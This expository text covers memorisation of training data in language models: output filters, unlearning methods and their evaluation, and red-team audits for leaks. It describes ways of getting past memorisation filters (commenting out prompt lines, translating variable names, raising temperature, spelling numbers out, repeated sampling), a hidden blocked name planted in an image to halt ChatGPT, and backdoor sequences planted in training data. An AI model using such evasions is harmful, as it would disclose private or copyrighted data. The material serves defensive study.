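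A 50-token passage contains 41 overlapping sequences of ten tokens. Changing every tenth token alters all 41, so the filter finds no match even though 45 of the 50 tokens are unchanged.

Short items such as phone numbers can get past the filter unaltered. A phone number may take up fewer than ten tokens, and then each listed sequence that contains it also includes neighbouring words. The filter misses the number if the model gives it in a different sentence. The developer could list the number by itself, but would first have to know that it was in the training data.

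Ippolito and colleagues also tested Copilot with its Block setting on. They gave it the opening of a well-known function from the video game Quake, and it correctly stopped before completing the function. When they put a comment symbol at the start of each line of the prompt, Copilot wrote the whole function as comments. When they translated the variable names into French, it completed the function with French names. Copilot's output also got past the filter without these changes to the prompt, when it differed from the original in capitalisation, spacing or small errors.

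The results were similar for plain English text. Given the first 100 words of 42 open-source licences, a version of GPT-3 continued 30 of them almost exactly. It continued 25 when the same openings were in lower case, also in lower case, and 13 when they were in capitals. These experiments used no filter, but a case-sensitive filter that looks for exact matches would miss most of the altered copies.

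These results are for models and filters from 2022. A developer can easily fix some of the weaknesses, for example by ignoring capitals and spacing when comparing texts. Translation is harder to catch, because a patient's diagnosis in French may share no words with the English record. A user can also ask for a phone number spelled out in words or with its digits reversed. Newer models are better at following such instructions, so these requests may well succeed more often against a filter that has not improved.

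### Looking for near-copies

A filter can catch small changes by looking for similarity instead of an exact match. One method counts how many shorter sequences match. The 50-token passage with every tenth token changed has no matching ten-token sequences, but 25 of its 46 five-token sequences still match. A filter that blocks text when at least half of these match would stop it. Another method counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other.

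The developer then has to decide how closely an output can resemble training text before the filter blocks it. Short sequences are often common phrases, so a strict filter will block ordinary contracts, recipes and permitted quotations, while a lenient one will let through lightly edited copies. Ippolito and colleagues used a similarity score to count near-copies and found up to twice as many memorised passages as an exact-match test did. They warned that using the same score as a defence could block too much legitimate text. They also expected people to look for ways round each new definition of similarity.

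Xiong and colleagues conclude in their 2025 survey that existing methods of choosing tokens do not reliably prevent extraction, and they list how to design a better one as an open question.

In 2022, GitHub's published description of its filter mentioned near matches, but changing the variable names was enough to get past the filter. GitHub now describes the filter as hiding a match "or a near match", which doesn't show that it has become stronger, since the earlier description also covered near matches.

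### Google's recitation block

Google runs a filter on Gemini, its family of hosted models. When the filter stops an answer, the developer using the service receives the code RECITATION. According to Google's *Troubleshooting guide*, this means the output "may resemble certain data". Google Cloud describes the reason as "unauthorized citations". Google does not specify in either description which data the filter protects or how close the resemblance must be.

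In August 2026 the guide still advised developers who met this block to make their prompts more distinctive and raise the temperature, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. This is sensible advice for someone whose original work has triggered the filter by accident, but a higher temperature also tends to produce small variations in memorised text, and a filter for close matches may miss the altered text.

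In fine-tuning experiments by Liu and colleagues, the filter blocked some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's output, but matching runs of 50 words or more still covered 41.6% of *Sapiens*. The researchers collected this text over many answers, and a patient user could do the same.

The filter also stops people from working with their own documents. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, a post on Google's developer forum, Halas describes trying to use Gemini to translate text from their own website. Gemini stopped, and every source it cited was a page on that site. Someone replied that the block could not be bypassed. Another post, *finishReason*, reports a growing number of such stops in a legal assistant built on a Gemini 3 model. Users had uploaded their own contracts, leases and police reports, and the answers broke off partway through.

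These are individual complaints and don't show how common the problem is. But they fit a basic limit of matching: a filter that sees only the output cannot tell whether the words came from the model's weights or from the user's prompt. Exempting text that already appears in the prompt would avoid some of these errors without disclosing anything the user didn't already have.

### Recognising personal data by its form

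A filter can also look for text that has the form of personal data, so it can catch items that nobody has listed. The simplest filters of this kind match patterns, such as the @ sign and domain name in an email address, or the fixed letters at the start of many access keys for online services. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so a program can rule out about nine in ten random strings of the right length. Pattern matching doesn't work for passwords that people make up, because they have no such pattern.

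Names and medical details have no fixed form, so developers use a classifier, a model trained to label words as names, addresses, diagnoses and so on. Gemini appears to have a filter of this general kind. *Gemini.Types.Enums.FinishReason*, a documentation page for the independent programming library GeminiEx, lists separate codes for sensitive personal data and recitation.

Neither method can determine from a phone number alone whether it belongs to a private person or a dental surgery, or whether the model memorised it or made it up. Blocking every phone number would protect people's privacy but make an assistant much less useful.

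Classifiers also make mistakes, and repeated attempts can exploit them. Suppose a model outputs a memorised number in 1% of attempts and the classifier misses 2% of those outputs at random. Each attempt then has a 0.02% chance of disclosing the number. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one disclosure is about 86%. If instead a certain wording always gets past the classifier, a user who finds it has a 1% chance of getting the number on each attempt.

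### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT ended a conversation whenever it was about to write certain names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a fixed filter on the product's output. The same names caused no problems when developers used OpenAI's models through its API, so the filter covered only one way of accessing the models.

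At least some of the names probably had nothing to do with memorised data. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been in prison for bribery. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, had written about ChatGPT's false accusations against him. Other cases may have involved privacy. In *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, Techdirt infers that OpenAI blocked Guido Scorza's name because he asked for his data to be deleted. OpenAI would not discuss individual cases, but a spokesman said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

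A name is a poor way to identify one person. Many people share the best-known blocked name, David Mayer. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. ChatGPT would refuse the whole task, even though it didn't concern the person the filter was meant to protect. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged this name by mistake, and removed the block in early December 2024. The other names users had found were still blocked then.

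The filter also gave outsiders a way to interrupt other people's work. Riley Goodside, who worked on prompts at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint lettering in an image of a maths problem. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user might not have seen why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

### Keeping a list of what must stay hidden

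To block particular phone numbers, a developer needs some record of them, so someone who asks a company to delete their number may end up on a new list of people who want their numbers kept private. If that list leaks, it could do more harm than the model, because it puts all the sensitive numbers in one place.

Developers can reduce this risk by storing a hash of each number instead of the number itself. A suitable hash function is practically impossible to reverse directly, but anyone who obtains the list can hash every possible phone number and check which results match the stored hashes. Ten digits allow only 10 billion combinations, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds.

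A deliberately slow hash function gives only limited protection. If each calculation takes a tenth of a second, trying every number takes about 32 years on one processor but less than 12 days on a thousand. The filter would also have to spend that tenth of a second on every number it checks. Mixing a secret key into each hash gives better protection, as long as the key stays secret. But the filter has to use the key, so an intruder who controls the filter can still test guesses.

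A Bloom filter partly protects the list it encodes because it also matches some items that aren't on the list. Suppose a developer lists 100,000 phone numbers and an intruder tests all 10 billion possibilities. At 10 bits per listed number, about 82 million unlisted numbers will also match, so only about one match in 800 is real. At 30 bits, only about 5,500 unlisted numbers will match, and roughly 95% of matches will be real. Using more bits therefore reduces false alarms for users but also makes the list easier for an intruder to recover.

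Outsiders may not need to steal the list of blocked items to learn what is on it. Users worked out several of the names that ChatGPT blocked by trying names and sharing the results on social media. Somebody could do the same with phone numbers by asking a model to repeat candidates and noting which ones the filter stops. A developer can prevent this by blocking all phone numbers, but then the assistant can no longer help someone tidy up their own address book.

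## Can memorised data be removed from the weights without retraining?

Researchers can edit a model's weights so that it stops reproducing chosen passages, often within minutes and with little loss of ability. However, there is only weak evidence that these edits remove the passages rather than hide them. In a 2026 test, two edited models had stopped copying from the Harry Potter books altogether, but much of the copying returned when researchers stored the models at lower precision, a routine way to save memory.

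Every method of this kind starts from a forget set, so it can deal only with text that the developer already knows about.

### Running training backwards

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, took the most direct approach. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for a passage of tokens x₁ to x_T is

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

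The loss is low when the model gives every token in the passage a high probability. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the forget set.

Suppose a model has memorised a phone number and, for the last digit, assigns a probability of 90% to the correct token, "7", and 10% to "3". It computes these probabilities from a score for each token. With a step size of 1, each step of gradient ascent lowers the score of "7" by 1 − p, where p is the current probability of "7", and raises the score of "3" by the same amount.

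| Steps taken | Probability of "7" | Loss | Size of the next push (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 64% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 23% | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.14% | 6.59 | 0.999 |
| 20 | About 3 in a trillion | 26.6 | 1.00 |

In ordinary training the push shrinks as the digit's probability p approaches 1, but in gradient ascent it grows as p falls. By step 10 p is almost zero, yet every later step still pushes at nearly full strength and divides p by about seven. The loss has no upper limit, so the process continues until someone decides to stop it. In a real model the scores come from weights that also produce every other sentence, so pushing them this hard makes the model's other predictions worse too.

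Jang and colleagues stopped unlearning when the model predicted the text to be forgotten no better than text it had never seen. They measured how often the model's first choice was the correct next token, and what share of the ten-token sequences in its continuation matched the original. They tested GPT-Neo models on 32 passages of 200 tokens each. In the model with 2.7 billion weights, the share of correct first choices fell from 93.4% to 31.0%, while average accuracy on nine general tests fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. The damage was much greater in the smallest model, with 125 million weights, whose score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6. Jang and colleagues estimate that unlearning took about 3.5 million times less computation than retraining a comparable model.

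The damage also depended on how much text was unlearned at once and on the kind of text. Unlearning 128 passages together harmed models of every size, but unlearning them in four successive groups of 32 did almost no harm, and the earlier groups stayed forgotten. In a test on the 1.3-billion-weight model, unlearning emails lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points, while unlearning patent texts lowered it by 4.5.

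Before unlearning, the same model could complete a publisher's list of office addresses. Once the list was "forgotten", the model reproduced about 3% of the rest of it and otherwise wrote garbled phrases about "levels" and "Publishers". A model that had never seen the page would probably have written a plausible list of invented addresses.

### Limiting the push

In a survey, Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call gradient ascent "notoriously unstable at scale". Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows the collapse. It works like DPO, the preference training used on hospital records, but has only a rejected text and no preferred one. Let π be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set passage y after a prompt x, and π₀ the probability from the original model. Then

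r = log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · r)

The derivative of this loss with respect to r is 2σ(βr), which is the size of the gradient relative to that of gradient ascent. At the start r is 0 and this ratio is 1, so the two methods begin identically. If β is 0.1 and each token in a 50-token passage has become about 2.5 times less likely, r is about −46 and the ratio has fallen to 0.02.

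A weaker push can still ruin a model if training goes on long enough, so developers usually add a term that protects other data:

total loss = forget loss + λ · retain loss

The retain loss rises when the model's predictions on other text drift from those of the original model. Developers often measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. The constant λ sets the weight of the retain loss. This approach needs a sample of the text to protect, and it works less well for text unlike that sample.

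Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, add a stopping rule. Their method, MASC, compares the score of each forget-set token with the combined scores of the model's most likely alternatives. It pushes down only the tokens that still dominate, and stops once few enough of them do. This leads to a mathematical limit on exact copying. If at least a share 1 − α of a passage's T tokens each have a probability of at most ρ, then

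probability of the exact passage ≤ ρ^⌈(1−α)T⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With ρ at one half and α at 20%, the limit for a 50-token passage is about one in a trillion. For a four-token door code it is one in sixteen, and a code at that limit would have a 48% chance of appearing within ten attempts. The formula therefore gives strong protection to pages of prose and little to short secrets. It also says nothing about paraphrases, as Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge.

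### Changing only some of the tokens

Most words in a sensitive passage are harmless. Gradient ascent on "Mrs Keller was admitted with pneumonia" penalises "was" and "with" as heavily as the name and the diagnosis. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, try to find the tokens that carry the information. They hide the nouns in a question and measure how much the probability of each token in the answer changes. They combine this with a measure of the model's uncertainty to score each token, then apply an unlearning method such as gradient ascent or NPO only to the highest-scoring tokens. On models with up to 8 billion weights, they report better forgetting and less damage than when the same methods are applied to whole passages.

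*Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) targets one token in a memorised passage, skips the next five, targets another, and so on. At each target, it takes the model's ten most likely tokens, removes the memorised one and trains the model to match the probabilities of the rest. A second loss keeps the model's predictions unchanged everywhere else. The aim is to make the model leave the memorised text early and continue in other words, without losing its knowledge of what the text is about.

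To test this, Russinovich and Salem trained four models of 6 to 8 billion weights until they could recite ten synthetic articles of about 380 words. The method cut the longest word sequence that the output shared with an article from more than 360 words to four or five. For well-known books that the models had memorised in pretraining, the longest shared sequence fell to between two and five words. They reported that general ability fell by under 1%, although their results show Qwen losing about two percentage points on Winogrande, a test of common sense. When they left out the second loss, the model's general ability collapsed. When they targeted every token, the model began to repeat words.

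Obliviate suits a publisher's complaint better than a patient's because it deliberately keeps the meaning of the text. Russinovich and Salem note that someone could still draw out the content with yes-or-no questions. A short password might also fit between two targeted tokens and be missed. The method skips any token that the model predicts with complete certainty, because there is no sensible replacement. Russinovich and Salem designed it for ordinary use, not to resist a determined attacker, but they ran one adversarial test, in which a program searched for the shortest prompt that would make the model produce the opening of a Harry Potter book. After the edit, the prompt had to be longer than the text it produced, as it was for reworded sentences that the model had never seen.

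### Finding weights and switching them off

A developer might try to remove a memorised passage without retraining by finding the weights that produce it and setting them to zero. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compared eleven methods of this type with six alternatives. They built TinyMem, a set of small models that train quickly on number sequences or Wikipedia text, and planted two kinds of altered sequence in the training data. "Noise" sequences contained small random changes, and "backdoor" sequences contained a trigger followed by one token repeated to the end. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model completed the altered version exactly under greedy decoding.

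Three of the alternatives, called regularisers, work during the original training:

- Spectral norm regularisation discourages weights that make the output very sensitive to small changes in the input.
- Loss truncation skips the examples that the model predicts worst.
- Example-tied dropout reserves some weights for individual examples and discards them at the end.

The other three fine-tune the finished model on corrected versions of the altered sequences ("clean"), on all the unaltered data ("extra"), or on both.

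Five of the eleven unlearning methods switch off neurons, the units that combine many weights, and six switch off individual weights. The methods differ mainly in how they choose what to switch off. One of the six, BalancedSubnet, trains an on-off switch for each weight to find a small group that the memorised sequences depend on, with a penalty that steers it away from weights that matter for other text. The researchers devised this method and four of the other weight-based ones.

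The table covers two of the four small-model settings. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Times are in seconds, and for the regularisers they are the extra training time.

| Method | Maths, noise: memorised | Accuracy | Time | Language, backdoor: memorised | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 34.7% | 97.0% | – | 100% | 63.2 | – |
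| Spectral norm | 0.1% | 96.8% | 14,469 | 16.5% | 57.6 | 180 |
| Loss truncation | 12.0% | 95.3% | 1,554 | 13.6% | 56.9 | 5,069 |
| Example-tied dropout | 0% | 41.6% | 5,081 | 0% | Infinite | 37 |
| Fine-tuning, clean | 0% | 87.8% | 2.7 | 0% | 79.9 | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuning, extra | 0% | 97.0% | 25 | 0% | 57.6 | 3,649 |
| Fine-tuning, both | 0% | 97.0% | 27 | 0% | 57.9 | 3,761 |
| Hard Concrete (neurons) | 9.1% | 94.7% | 0.2 | 100% | 63.0 | 1.6 |
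| Slimming (neurons) | 3.0% | 90.3% | 1.5 | 100% | 63.0 | 58 |
| Activations (neurons) | 0% | 87.4% | 0.3 | 100% | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients (neurons) | 0.6% | 87.7% | 5,552 | 100% | 63.1 | 2,385 |
| Zero (neurons) | 29.3% | 92.9% | 33 | 100% | 63.0 | 58 |
| Greedy (weights) | 6.0% | 95.9% | 17 | 95.1% | 105.2 | 531 |
| Second Order (weights) | 0.8% | 87.0% | 313 | 100% | 63.1 | 937 |
| Durable (weights) | 0.8% | 94.3% | 0.4 | 93.5% | 190.0 | 0.3 |
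| Durable-aggregate (weights) | 1.0% | 94.3% | 0.3 | 100% | 612.5 | 0.4 |
| Subnet (weights) | 0.8% | 92.8% | 0.2 | 96.8% | 109.8 | 0.2 |
| BalancedSubnet (weights) | 0.1% | 96.1% | 6.0 | 0% | 71.9 | 918 |

BalancedSubnet also did well in the other two settings. It cut memorised backdoors in the maths model from 99.5% to zero in six seconds and left accuracy at 96.8%. In the language model, it cut memorised noise from 13.1% to zero in 93 seconds, and perplexity rose only from 56.9 to 57.2. No other unlearning method succeeded in all four settings.

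Fine-tuning on the extra data worked better than BalancedSubnet on language backdoors, leaving no memorised sequences and giving lower perplexity, but it took four times as long. Sakarvadia and colleagues reject fine-tuning because of the computation it requires. That objection is fair for a large model, where the "extra" data would be most of the web, but weaker for a hospital that has fine-tuned a model on a few thousand records.

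They then tried the unlearning methods on two Pythia models, using sequences that other researchers had extracted. On the model with 2.8 billion weights, BalancedSubnet reduced the memorised share from 53.5% to 9.1% in 89 seconds, and perplexity rose from 22.0 to 23.0. On the model with 6.9 billion weights, it reduced the share from 89.3% to 6.5% in 233 seconds, and perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7. Greedy reduced the share to 1.4% on the larger model but took ten hours and raised perplexity to 34.6.

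In a later comparison, *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) did not reproduce the result on the larger model. They started from the same 89.3%, but 86.7% of the sequences remained memorised after BalancedSubnet. For the smaller Pythia model, the two papers roughly agree on the memorised share but not on the damage, with Zhang and colleagues measuring a perplexity of 31.5. The method has several settings to tune, which may explain the difference, but until someone explains it, the 6.5% figure is not a safe basis for a decision. Zhang and colleagues also found that spectral norm regularisation and loss truncation left every language backdoor memorised. Sakarvadia and colleagues concluded that neither method worked on language models, and this finding fits that conclusion better than the low figures in their table do.

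The evidence also lacks a comparison with models retrained without the altered sequences. TinyMem models take little compute to train, so the researchers could have made this comparison, but their tables compare each edited model only with the original. Setting a weight to zero doesn't by itself show that a sequence has been removed, and the researchers tested for removal by checking whether the model repeated the sequence when prompted once.

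Zhang and colleagues' own method leaves the weights unchanged. While the model runs, the method checks the internal signals at each token for a pattern associated with memorised text, and subtracts a correction when the pattern is strong. The check requires almost no extra computation. In a test on personal records that a 7-billion-weight model had seen three times, full reproduction fell from 77% to 1%, but the model's utility score fell from 0.61 to 0.22. For records seen eight times, reproduction fell only from 100% to 84%. The method is designed to suppress memorised data, not remove it, so anyone who runs the model without the correction gets the original model back.

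### Measuring success against the right target

Two widely used tests compare the edited model with a reference model trained without the data to be forgotten. In TOFU, researchers fine-tune a model on invented biographies, try to make it forget a tenth of them, and compare it with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. The main measure is a statistical test of whether the two models differ in how much more probability they assign to true answers than to false ones. MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It compares the edited model with the reference on a privacy test, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a text was in its training data.

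MUSE also scores how closely a model copies the forgotten text and how well it answers questions about it. Researchers usually treat lower scores on these measures as better, regardless of the reference scores. Di Gennaro and colleagues' results for the books show why this is a problem. In the table, RMU disrupts the model's internal signals for the forget set, and SimNPO is a version of NPO that adjusts for passage length and drops the comparison with the original model. The last column gives the copying score after the researchers reduced each weight to 4 bits.

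| Model | Copying | Knowledge of forgotten books | Other knowledge | Copying at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 | 94.0 |
| Retrained reference | 14.5 | 30.3 | 68.7 | 14.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain term | 0 | 0 | 41.2 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| NPO, retain term | 0 | 23.3 | 67.7 | 49.2 |
| SimNPO | 0 | 0 | 47.8 | 71.3 |
| RMU | 11.1 | 22.4 | 60.8 | 8.4 |
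| MASC | 0.9 | 30.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |

Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term get perfect scores for forgetting, but the resulting models can no longer answer anything. The reference model, which was not trained on the books, scores 14.5 for copying because any sensible English continuation shares some words with the real one. A score of zero therefore suggests that the model produced nonsense or nothing when given a passage from the books. MASC almost matches the reference on knowledge of the books, but it too copies less than the reference.

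Many other tests have no reference model for comparison. According to Yoon and colleagues, RWKU, which covers knowledge of real people and things, measures only how outputs change under a range of prompts. WMDP measures whether a model gets worse at answering questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and doesn't start from a list of training examples. Several researchers have used TOFU without its reference model and counted an answer as forgotten once the model stopped giving it, so a model trained to refuse would pass.

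### What comes back

The last column of the table shows the easiest way to undo an edit, which is to store the weights at lower precision. This is called quantisation. It lets people run a model on smaller computers, and most who do it have no interest in memorised text. At full precision, the version of NPO with a retain term showed no copying and almost no loss of other knowledge. At 4 bits, its copying score rose to 49.2. SimNPO's rose to 71.3, three quarters of the unedited model's score at the same precision. The retrained reference model's score barely changed, which is strong evidence that the edits had left the books in the weights.

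A likely explanation is that unlearning changes each weight very little. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so rounding may give an edited weight the same value it would have had without the edit.

After quantisation to 4 bits, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with a retain term still copied nothing, but its score for knowledge of the books rose from 0 to 29.0. On the news articles, quantisation raised the copying score from 6.3 to 39.4 for NPO with a retain term and from 8.0 to 37.6 for SimNPO. The reference model scored about 20 before and after quantisation.

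MASC and RMU remained effective on the books after quantisation. On the news articles, MASC's copying score rose from 1.1 to 5.8 but stayed below the reference. MASC took 65 seconds on one processor for the books, compared with 43 minutes for NPO with a retain term. But on the news articles it reduced the model's score for other knowledge from 54.9 to 23.1, and RMU removed hardly anything on TOFU. Quantisation is also a mild test. Di Gennaro and colleagues trained MASC as a small add-on to a frozen model, so a developer who published the add-on separately would also be publishing the original weights.

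Further training is a harder test. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a small amount of it restored information that a model had apparently forgotten, and others in which paraphrasing or translating the questions was enough to recover it. The clearest evidence is about safety fine-tuning rather than unlearning. Training Llama 3.1 405B on one novelist's work brought back much of the text that safety fine-tuning had suppressed. The methods in this section act on particular passages and might withstand further training better, but passing a 4-bit test does not show that they do. Wu and Zhou describe an evaluation with headings for memorisation, privacy and usefulness, but not for recovery.

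Repeated sampling can recover memorised data without access to the weights. Jang et al. and Sakarvadia et al. both used greedy decoding, so their tests would have missed the Pythia passage that sampling recovered and counted it as forgotten. An edit that cut a phone number's chance of appearing from 90% to 1% would probably pass their tests too, although a user who kept sampling would soon see the number. Russinovich and Salem included sampling in their tests of Obliviate and reported the worst result for each passage, which makes their low figures more convincing for ordinary use.

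### Who should get to call it unlearning?

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without an exact forget set. They would classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and refusal training as a form of alignment. They do not object to any of these aims, but they criticise researchers for often promising deletion in a paper's introduction and then offering as proof a model that has stopped answering.

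One example is a developer who trains a model on another company's worked solutions to maths problems without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. The edited model refuses those exact problems and passes the usual tests, but it is still better at maths than it would have been without the solutions. A model retrained without the solutions would lose that advantage. This difference matters less for a memorised phone number, which teaches a model almost nothing else, so the practical question is whether anyone can still extract the number.

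In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers and concluded that full retraining is generally infeasible for large models, and that outside auditors cannot get the training data anyway. They therefore set a looser goal than matching a retrained model: the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. This goal is easier to work with, but it leaves open how to establish that the model no longer memorises the text. NPO with a retain term seemed to come close to the goal on the Harry Potter books, but this result did not hold after researchers rounded the model's weights.

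There is also a theoretical objection. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, point out that developers train models in stages, and that two models can see the same data in a different order and end up with different weights. For a simple linear model, they show how gradient ascent affects this difference. If it is Δ₀ at the start, then after t steps it is

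Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and M depends on the forget set and the step size. In the directions that the forget set affects, every step multiplies the difference by more than one. At 10% growth per step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models move apart, so they can't both arrive at the same retrained reference.

Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in four different orders, then used gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO to unlearn the dataset that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. TOFU and MUSE both add their test material at the end of training,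 so their results may not hold for text from early in pretraining.

The proof covers gradient ascent, and the experiments cover only methods that use the forget set alone, so the claim doesn't extend to methods with a retain term, including MASC. The argument also assumes that both models have the same target. A developer who knows the training history could give each model its own reference model, trained through the same stages in the same order but without the forget set. Someone who downloads a model usually can't, because few developers publish that history in enough detail.

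Yoon and colleagues accept that nobody will retrain a frontier model to check an edit, so they suggest substitutes. If the sensitive data was added during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat only that stage without the data. A hospital that has fine-tuned a public model on its own discharge letters could do this and get a true reference for everything the letters contributed. For pretraining data, the developer can run the comparison on a much smaller model or use a copy saved before the model was trained on the data. Both give weaker evidence, because small models memorise less and an early copy also lacks everything the model learned later.

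## What can red-teaming find, and what does a clean result show?

Red-teaming can prove that a model leaks memorised data, but not that it doesn't. If testers find no leaks, they can calculate an upper limit on how often the model leaks in response to similar prompts. An attacker who uses different prompts may succeed much more often. Several of the edits in the previous section looked successful until somebody ran another test, so a clean result means little without a description of the tests.

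### Designing an audit

An audit should start by describing the attacker. A customer of a hosted model can usually only send prompts and read the answers, though some services also reveal token probabilities or let customers fine-tune the model. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do all of this without the developer's filters. The attacker's prior knowledge also matters. A former hospital clerk may remember how discharge letters begin, while a stranger may know only a patient's name.

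The tester then writes probes, which are prompts meant to bring out memorised text. A targeted probe aims at a chosen item, for example by supplying the words that came before it in the training data. With an untargeted probe, the tester looks for any training text in the output. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared both kinds on three base models whose training data is public. They ran each prompt ten times and searched the whole training corpus for matches of at least 50 tokens. The ranges cover the different models and corpora.

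| What the model received | Outputs with a long match | Prompts with a long match in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| A sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% | – |

The 41.4% came from OLMo 3, the largest of the three, which mostly produced coding exercises and other code. Much of what the models reproduced without a prompt was harmless text that recurs across the web, such as software licences. But 6.6% of the unprompted outputs from Comma, another of the models, contained a long passage that occurs only once in its training data, compared with 5.1% when the researchers supplied the start of a document. A tester who used only targeted probes would have missed this. All three were base models, so assistants may behave differently.

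Testers also have to choose which kinds of data to look for. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeated email addresses verbatim more often than any other kind of personal data tested, and phone numbers much less often. A clean test on phone numbers is therefore weak evidence that a model won't repeat email addresses.

A single try will usually miss an unlikely leak, so the tester should run each probe many times with random sampling. Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which random sampling nearly doubled the risk of leakage compared with greedy decoding.

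The next step is to match the outputs against the training data. When Barmina and colleagues supplied the start of a document, the models continued that document correctly in only 1.0–2.2% of cases. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so a tester who checked only the expected continuation would have missed them. Searching all the training data requires a lot of computation, though, and building the index for OLMo 3's data took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time. An exact search also misses paraphrases, so an audit of patient records needs a second check, by a person or a classifier, for reworded facts.

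The tester also has to decide what counts as a leak. When Zhang and colleagues applied their correction to invented records that a model had seen eight times, the model no longer reproduced 16% of the records in full, but it still gave the email address from every one. A test that counted only complete records as leaks would have missed the email addresses from that 16%.

### Telling leaks from guesses

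A model can produce a true statement about someone without having memorised it. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), an audit of a model trained on health records, about 12% of patients had a record of depression, so a model that guessed "depression" for everybody would be right about 12% of the time. The researchers therefore compared patients in the training data with patients whose records they had held back. They found no sign that the model disclosed depression more often for the training patients. When they tested how well the model reconstructed records, it did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on training patients.

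Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this comparison into a general test. They take texts that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training ended, and match them to the suspected leaks in source, format and length. They score every text by the probability that the model gives it. For a suspected leak and N of these control texts, they calculate

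p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 controls scores as high as the suspected leak, p is 0.1%. If the tester accepts only results with p at or below 1%, a text the model never saw has at most a 1% chance of being mistaken for a leak. The test needs at least 99 controls for p to be as low as 1%.

Short matches were unreliable evidence of memorisation. OLMo 2 32B correctly completed the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data, but also for 1.84% of passages that were not in it. Guessing would therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent leaks. For 50-token endings, Barmina and colleagues quote rates of 0.74% and 0.02% from the same research, so a match of that length is strong evidence of memorisation.

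Most phone numbers and email addresses are much shorter than 50 tokens, and the prompt may give part of the answer away. A person's name and employer, for example, make up most of a typical work email address. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) scores how strongly each prompt hints at its answer. In a multilingual model with 560 million weights, Italian had the most exact matches for email addresses, 17, with an average hint score of 0.92. The language averages ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, so few of these matches are clear evidence of memorisation.

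Cooper and colleagues stress that another prompt might still extract a text that fails the comparison. A text that passes is not always a practical risk, either. They showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised passages from books with probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁷, far too low for anyone to obtain the passages by sampling. They suggest calling a text extractable only if the model has memorised it and would almost certainly output it within a realistic number of attempts.

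### Planting secrets to see what a model memorises

A developer who has not yet trained the model can plant secrets in its training data and check for them afterwards. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, call these planted strings canaries. They chose a fixed form of words, "The random number is", and completed it with nine random digits. They put the sentence into the training data and trained a model in the usual way. Then they worked out how likely the model considered the planted number compared with every other nine-digit number, and ranked them all. The exposure score is

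exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

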